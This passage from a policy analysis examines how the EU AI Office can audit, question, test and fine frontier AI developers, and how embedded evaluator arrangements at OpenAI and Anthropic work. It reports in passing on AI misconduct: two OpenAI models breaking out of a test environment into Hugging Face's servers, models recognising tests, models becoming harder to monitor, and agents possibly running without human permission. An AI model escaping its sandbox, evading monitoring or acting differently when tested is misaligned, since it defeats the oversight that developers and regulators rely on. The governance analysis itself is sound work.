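It is harder to find a reviewer with the right skills. Large accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but have little experience with advanced AI. Organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two for a more ambitious review every 12 months, which would fit the yearly schedule of Measure 1.3. They also warn of a conflict of interest if a reviewer sells the company other services, including model evaluations. The company would be wise to choose a reviewer other than the organisation it pays to test its models under Appendix 3.5.

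In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to judge a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Such an audit would check whether the policies are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. The researchers argue that rigorous model tests are not enough because risk also depends on computing hardware and on how the company makes decisions. A model used only inside the company can also cause harm.

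They propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. An audit today could catch the sales manager's shortcut, but might miss it if someone deliberately hid it.

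The paper's many co-authors include Bengio, one of the three chairs of the Safety and Security chapter, and two of the chapter's vice-chairs, although according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Many of the other co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and could benefit from greater demand for that work.

### The case against

Reviews cost money and take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of this burden is the same whatever the scope of the review, so it is heavier for small companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's requirements for compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing compliance systems. An additional outside review could make this worse, although a company that has done a thorough Framework assessment would already have much of the material for it.

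Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a reviewer may learn how a company protects its models, and a leak could help someone steal one. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They say that banks and cloud providers face the same problem and manage it by screening reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. These precautions should be enough for the vetting records in the example, since the reviewer doesn't need access to the model.

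A review can also create false confidence. Auditors want to keep their clients, and X's change of auditor shows how easily a company can replace a critical one. Staff may hide problems because they fear retaliation, or because a written finding could later count as evidence of negligence. Brundage and colleagues propose two safeguards that AI audits under the Code lack: standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

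The strongest objection is that vague commitments are hard to review. A reviewer can't say much about a promise to "consider additional monitoring where suitable", because almost any conduct would satisfy it. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews of such promises could become a box-ticking exercise. They recommend commitments that state what the company will do and under what conditions. But a company that expects a review also has a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

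The Code only partly prevents this. Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers to be "measurable", so a reviewer can determine whether a model has reached one. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. The Model Report must give more detail on the safeguards the company has implemented, so a reviewer should check the company against that report as well as the Framework. Checking against the Framework alone might confirm little more than that the company has some form of vetting.

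The case for reviews seems stronger for specific promises than for general ones. A yearly check of vetting, monitoring and approval records would be fairly cheap and would show whether the company keeps such promises, which nobody outside it now has to verify. It wouldn't show whether the Framework is any good. Evaluators with long-term access to a company's staff and records might see more, and the European Commission is seeking expert input on such embedded evaluations.

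### Choices that a compliance review would miss

A company can follow its Framework fully and still make questionable decisions about what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that many such decisions look like technical details, so outsiders have no clear opportunity to contest them. The Code requires companies to justify some of their criteria, but leaves them much discretion over which choices to explain and how fully.

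One of her examples is how OpenAI scored tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the model's abilities than understate them. OpenAI disclosed the choice but didn't present it as a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

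How a company counts refusals can decide which safeguards a model gets. Suppose a model solves 19 of the 50 hacking tasks, refuses 8 and fails the other 23. If the company counts refusals as failures, the model scores 19 and falls below the 25-task tier, but if it counts them as successes, the model scores 27 and reaches the tier. A compliance reviewer would approve either result as long as the company had followed its own scoring rule.

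Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release the same model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not determine how much loss is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where companies have to make value judgements. Each company would state what it decided at each point and on what principles. The AI Office could then see which companies differ from the rest and ask them why, but it wouldn't prescribe the decisions.

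This would help assess adequacy, which compliance reviews leave open. It wouldn't show whether companies tell the truth about their choices, so it would complement outside checks but couldn't replace them. The AI Office could also start small without waiting for a revision of the Code. Measure 7.3 already requires each company to describe how it scored its evaluations, so the office could compare how companies treat refusals. The public would see the comparison only if the AI Office or the companies chose to publish it.

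## What can the AI Office demand and test for itself?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand a provider's records and test its models, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. It can measure what a model can do and check whether the provider follows its Framework. The Code does not require any other outsider to do both. The AI Act assigns some of these powers to the Office and others to the Commission, but Article 3(47) treats the two as one body.

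The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough.

The 2026 amendment did not weaken these powers. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage the amendment changed, and it shows no changes to Articles 91, 92 and 101. Before the amendment was adopted, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay for high-risk systems did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

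### Demanding documents

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

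The AI Office could use this power in the case of the hypothetical company whose sales manager gave customers advanced hacking abilities before anyone had vetted them. An employee could report this through the whistleblower tool that Mätzler says the Office has launched. The Office could then ask for a list of every account with these abilities and the date of each identity check.

Article 91 lets the Office request information without a tip-off or any suspicion of a breach. It could therefore ask every Signatory for its yearly Framework assessment, even though the Code doesn't oblige companies to send it.

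But the company compiles the answer itself. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions searching offices or interviewing staff, so the Office might not notice a false list unless someone inside the company supplied the original records.

### Testing a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. The Office may test a model to assess the provider's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without having to request documents first.

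The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of these powers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Evaluators the provider hires are entitled only to "adequate" access, and the provider initially decides what that means.

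The Commission may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how many requests the system must handle. A slow connection can ruin a test. If a company allowed 100 requests an hour, a test of 20,000 requests would take more than eight days.

The Commission can order the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. But like private evaluators, it may be unable to confirm that every log is off.

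### Who works for whom

An evaluator that a provider hires, an expert whom the Commission appoints and a member of the scientific panel may have similar qualifications, but their roles are quite different:

| | Evaluator hired by the provider | Expert appointed by the Commission | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 92(2) of the Act | Article 68 of the Act |
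| Who chooses | The provider | The Commission | The Commission, after a public call |
| Task | Tests the model before release | Tests a model on the Commission's behalf | Advises the AI Office and alerts it to risks |
| Independent of | The provider in question | Every AI provider | Every AI provider |
| Access | What the provider grants under the Code | What the Commission demands | No direct access to models; can ask the Commission to request information |

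The rules for appointed experts fill several gaps in the Code's definition of independence. When the Commission assesses an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the provider under test "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who had recently worked for a rival would therefore have to explain this, whereas the Code's definition doesn't mention rivals. But the Commission only has to consider such ties, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

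The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The company whose model is being tested may object in writing to an expert, but it cannot veto the choice.

The panel supports enforcement but does not run it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and must publish declarations of interest. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, the Commission appointed all 60 experts, with terms starting in June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

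The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that can prompt an evaluation under Article 92. An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, or at least 31 on a panel of 60. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the members, or 20, agree. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it.

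Panel members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the rules provide pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Investigating a model thoroughly and persuading 30 colleagues is a lot of unpaid work, so the panel may issue few alerts that the Office hasn't encouraged.

### Restricting a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the provider offers suitable commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding instead.

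These steps could take months, so the implementing regulation adds a faster one for urgent cases. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement (the evidence points to one at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

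A provider might challenge this power in court. Article 101(6) requires the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and blocking a release seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and the interim measure only imposes the restriction earlier.

### Fines, and what signing the Code changes

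The Commission may fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, or 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. This fixed limit exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

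Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft of further rules with the same periods, in which six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years.

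Signing the Code can affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", which covers commitments whether or not the company kept them, but it doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A Signatory that carried out the Measures and still breached the Act would have a good argument for a lower fine. If a Signatory ignored the Code, its signature could count against it, because it could hardly claim not to have known what was expected.

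A Signatory can expect the Office to focus on whether it follows the Code and to ask it fewer questions, but signing doesn't limit the Office's formal powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first requests under Article 91 on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date. In an interview published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis, dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August, three days after Euractiv reported it.

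Accounts also differ on who received the requests. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says more than 30 companies received them. Euractiv gives that figure only for the copyright questions, and reports that some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety and security. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55. The safety questions therefore seem to have gone to fewer companies than the copyright questions.

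Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but says the Commission has not published a full list. Virkkunen declined to name any company. She said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A large developer's absence from the list would therefore not mean that the Office was ignoring it.

Virkkunen described four subjects of the safety questions:

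- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Office may also ask non-signatories about outside evaluators. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the answer helps show whether a company's testing is state of the art.

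If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, so the Commission seems to have added this step.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about attacks by AI systems. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In late November, it was still gathering information about the incidents.

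### Does the Office have enough people?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and expects about 40 more posts in the two during 2027.

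The policy organisation Pour Demain considers the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and, according to Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the Commission filled all 40 new posts, the two units would have about 111 people, and some of them would work on other parts of the Act.

As a rough calculation, suppose 40 people formed eight teams of five and did nothing but test models, and each test of one risk took a team 20 business days. In a working year of 220 days, they could complete 88 tests, enough to cover the four specified risks for 22 models. Ten providers that each released three models a year would release 30. In reality, the same people also have to read Frameworks and Model Reports, negotiate with companies and follow up incidents.

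The Office doesn't need to test every model, because companies must do their own testing. It needs enough capacity to check doubtful results and to make companies believe it might check theirs. The Commission can appoint experts to add to this capacity, but the field is small and many evaluators have recently worked for one of these companies. As companies hire more evaluators, the Commission has fewer it can appoint without a conflict of interest.

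The AI Office's hiring has improved. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an earlier period when the Office had about 125 staff but no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the adviser, who supports model testing. But the 2026 amendment added to the Office's work, and it now also oversees many AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission.

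### Models that never leave the company

The duties clearly apply to some models before release. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk, and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The dispute is about models that a company never intends to put on the market.

Huxiu argues that the Act does not cover powerful models that companies keep to themselves. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes research models and prototypes, and its duties apply only to companies that place a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company that keeps its model to itself has no duty to evaluate it, secure it or report accidents involving it.

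Recital 97 gives the AI Office an argument for a wider reading. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses count. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that writes most of the code for its public chatbot. The Office could argue that the service depends on the model, while the company could reply that the model is only a tool, like the computers its engineers use. The company probably has the better case, because a recital can't override the definitions in the articles.

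The question became urgent in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu treats this as a case of unreleased models falling outside the law, but Stan reports that one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If a version of Sol was already on the EU market, the Office could argue that the duties also covered the version under test, because the Commission's guidelines treat all development from the same large training run as part of one model's lifecycle. That argument would be harder to make about a separate model that OpenAI had never released.

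The Commission's power to stop a model from being "made available" might suggest that a company can breach the Act before release, but the power could equally apply to a model already on sale. In any case, an implementing regulation can't extend the Act's scope.

American states are also only beginning to cover the development stage. Huxiu points out that development is one of the triggers in an Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment.

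The AI Office can still learn something about unreleased models through the released ones. The Code requires a Model Report to describe any use of the model inside the company to develop or oversee other models. The Office could also use Article 91 to ask how an unreleased model helped to train or test a released one, since this may affect the released model's risks. It would have much less basis for demanding access to the unreleased model itself.

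## Would evaluators working inside the companies close the gap?

Evaluators working inside a company could close much of the gap, because they can test its models and see whether it keeps its promises. The arrangements companies had made by early December 2026 only partly achieve this. Most cover a few subjects and last weeks or months, and the company has a large say in what the evaluators may see and publish.

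The European Commission calls this approach embedded evaluation. Qualified evaluators from outside the company get "employee-like access" to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, so they can assess systemic risks.

### What an insider can see

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, sees three weaknesses in testing only the finished model shortly before release. First, a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. For example, tests of a finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because it happened much earlier in development. Second, risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Third, models may recognise the tests.

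At the hypothetical company whose sales manager gave customers advanced hacking abilities before anyone had vetted them, an embedded evaluator could test the model in September and find that it needs the vetting safeguard. In January, with access to the company's records, the evaluator could also compare the list of accounts with the identity checks and ask the vetting team why the two don't match.

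METR tried a similar combination in early 2026, when it assessed several companies as a whole instead of individual models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asks whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. Judging the means requires testing the models, and judging the opportunity requires knowing how well the company's safeguards work.

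In May, METR (2026) also checked Anthropic's reasoning about its own models by reviewing the part of a company risk report that deals with AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative.

For the next review, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just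 below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. An outsider with only the public report and the model could hardly have discovered how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights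 to publish.

METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked there since 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

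Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the ones that mattered.

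Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, but it could apply to almost any detailed account of how a company does its research. A right to redact anything non-public is much wider than the "narrow" redactions promised in the October announcement. METR began the work two months before that announcement, so the report may have followed older terms. Later reports will be a better test of that promise.

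A heavily redacted report could still be useful to the AI Office. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and the Office could use that table to decide what to request from the company under Article 91. The Office could reasonably argue that it needs the information, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

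### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
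| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model saved during the run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
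| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Its own report, subject to redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The pilot gives outsiders information they could not get from a public model, but it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the subjects they will study, but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept its pledge.

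Access to staff is especially limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

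Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of public reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency".

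Suppose the hypothetical company had the same terms. A member of the overworked vetting team could report the sales manager without the company finding out only if the company had approved that team member in advance. Even after a frank conversation, the evaluator would need either the account records or the company's confirmation before publishing anything. An evaluator with access only to training runs would have no account records to check.

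### Do these arrangements meet the Code's requirements?

Most of these arrangements seem compatible with the Code's definition of independence, which rules out dependence on the company and control by it. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. Transluce is doing its pilot unpaid, with OpenAI covering the computing costs. The Code itself requires companies to give evaluators this kind of support.

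The individual Transluce staff who take part also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. If it used the screening to keep out its harshest critics, Transluce would have a much weaker claim to be free from OpenAI's control.

Redactions are harder to classify. A company that removes evidence but leaves the conclusions unchanged probably doesn't control those conclusions in the Code's sense, but readers then have to accept them largely on trust. The terms with Apollo at least rule out redacting something simply because it is unfavourable.

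Goodfire's position is the least clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which includes debugging, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helped repair a model and then evaluated it, Goodfire would be judging its own work. The Code's definition doesn't address this problem, though a suitable conflict of interest policy should.

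Even a fully independent embedded evaluator might not fulfil the duty in Appendix 3.5 to test a particular model for each systemic risk before release. METR's November report on Anthropic estimates how fast the whole company is improving its models, so it can't replace those tests. The OpenAI assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they are mostly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI would still need outside tests for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, unless an exemption applied.

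Apollo's work might count towards the duty for loss of control. Four months is well above the Code's example of 20 business days, and the team's tests include unreleased models. But Apollo would have to test the version that OpenAI plans to release, or one similar enough for the results to apply, and finish before the release.

None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its Framework as a whole. They may find out whether particular safeguards work, since Apollo and METR are both examining how well OpenAI monitors its models. To close this gap, a company would have to ask its evaluators to check compliance with its whole Framework and give them the records they need, including records of how customers use the released models.

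The AI Office might not see everything the evaluators find. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't mention regulators. Confidentiality terms can also keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report, but the company could easily waive terms that protect only its own secrets for the AI Office.

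### Proposals for common terms

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to set a minimum standard in its open letter of 18 September 2026. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Besides independence and a range of evaluators, the letter calls for:

- **Access:** evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and be able to talk to staff privately.
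- **Openness:** evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection:** companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators should have funding that doesn't disappear after a critical report.

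OpenAI's pilot clearly falls short on access to staff but does better on access to the board, because Transluce can take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The METR report on Anthropic shows a weakness in the letter. "Intellectual property" could cover much of what Anthropic removed, so a company might redact most of the evidence and still claim to meet the condition.

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The call contains questions about matters that the existing agreements settle in different ways:

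- **Qualifications:** what should embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline for other external evaluators? How can they get credit for confidential work, and should a regulator grade them publicly?
- **Access:** should they see internal-only models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods? For how long, and who settles disputes if they need to widen the assessment?
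- **Publication:** when may a company redact or delay a report, and for how long? Should the report indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions?

The Office will choose participants on the basis of written proposals, and particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to. It mentions the Forum's letter, a GovAI white paper and a set of principles from Apollo Research as examples of existing proposals. The Office also plans to draw on AI companies' views. The evaluators with the most experience will thus help write the criteria for their own work, as they did at the July workshop on independence.

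The call does not make embedded evaluation compulsory, though the Office might eventually argue that the state of the art requires it for some risks.

### Capture, secrecy and the next invitation

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see its problems as the staff do. They may also want to work there, like the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AI Office's call mentions rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

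If new evaluators need three months to learn a company's systems, yearly rotation means spending a quarter of their time on learning, compared with an eighth if they stay for two years. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some of its knowledge. Rotation between competing companies would also require strict confidentiality rules.

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining the company for some time after an assessment, so that a positive report couldn't lead straight to a job. OpenAI's protocols already provide for such periods and for disclosing conflicts of interest. A long period might deter some of the few qualified people, but a year seems a modest requirement for access to a company's most sensitive information.

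Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies can't easily get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. On this view, embedded evaluators should spend more time producing new evidence about risks.

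Companies have some good reasons to want a delay before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. The Code usually limits this delay to 30 business days, but the limit protects only researchers who get access after release, so evaluators invited in earlier have to negotiate their own.

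Evaluators' dependence on future access is probably the hardest problem to solve by contract. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. There is no evidence that this will soften its findings, but a longer appointment that the company couldn't cancel over a critical report would remove the temptation to soften them.

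### Government teams and hired auditors

Hungary has instead proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena mentions. Public officials wouldn't depend on a company for their income or their next assignment. But the Commission's powers under Article 92 cover only individual evaluations, so a permanent team would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law. It would also take staff from an AI Office that is already understaffed.

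The United States is relying on voluntary promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists further deadlines for January 2027. By then, the companies must have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

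An auditor who checked those standards every year would provide something close to the compliance attestation that the EU Code lacks. But the commitment is only to hire an auditor, with no deadline for finishing the work. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its promises under the accord, so it may see no need to hire anyone new.

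## How have providers and critics responded?

Most leading Western AI companies signed the Code, with Meta the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published policies that promise less outside evaluation than the Code requires. OpenAI went well beyond its policy with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, but it reported no outside test of harmful manipulation and gave one evaluator only three days. Critics disagree about whether the Code asks too much or too little, though so far there is more evidence that it asks too little.

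### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. All the large companies that signed in 2025 were still listed, so only smaller ones seem to have dropped off. Many of the remaining signatories are also small and may have no model with systemic risk.

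Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His objection had some merit on outside evaluation, but Microsoft raised the same objection during drafting and still signed. Meta does accept some outside checks. It was among the companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor.

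Meta's refusal to sign the Code may bring it more requests for information, but outsiders can't tell whether it has, because the Commission won't name the companies it has questioned.

xAI accepted the most demanding chapter and rejected the two that apply to every provider. In a post on X in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It has therefore promised to use outside evaluators but not to fill in the Code's standard documentation form.

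Some companies signed with reservations. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in a blog post that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, for example by delaying approvals or exposing trade secrets. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in key parts of the Act. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* was more positive, saying that signing reinforced many of the safety and transparency measures the company already had.

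DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list of signatories either, so they have not committed under the Code to use outside evaluators.

### What the companies promise in writing

The companies' own policies are worded much more cautiously than Appendix 3.5, under which Signatories "ensure" outside evaluation. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's policy and an older OpenAI policy.

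| Policy | What it promises about outside evaluation |
|---|---|
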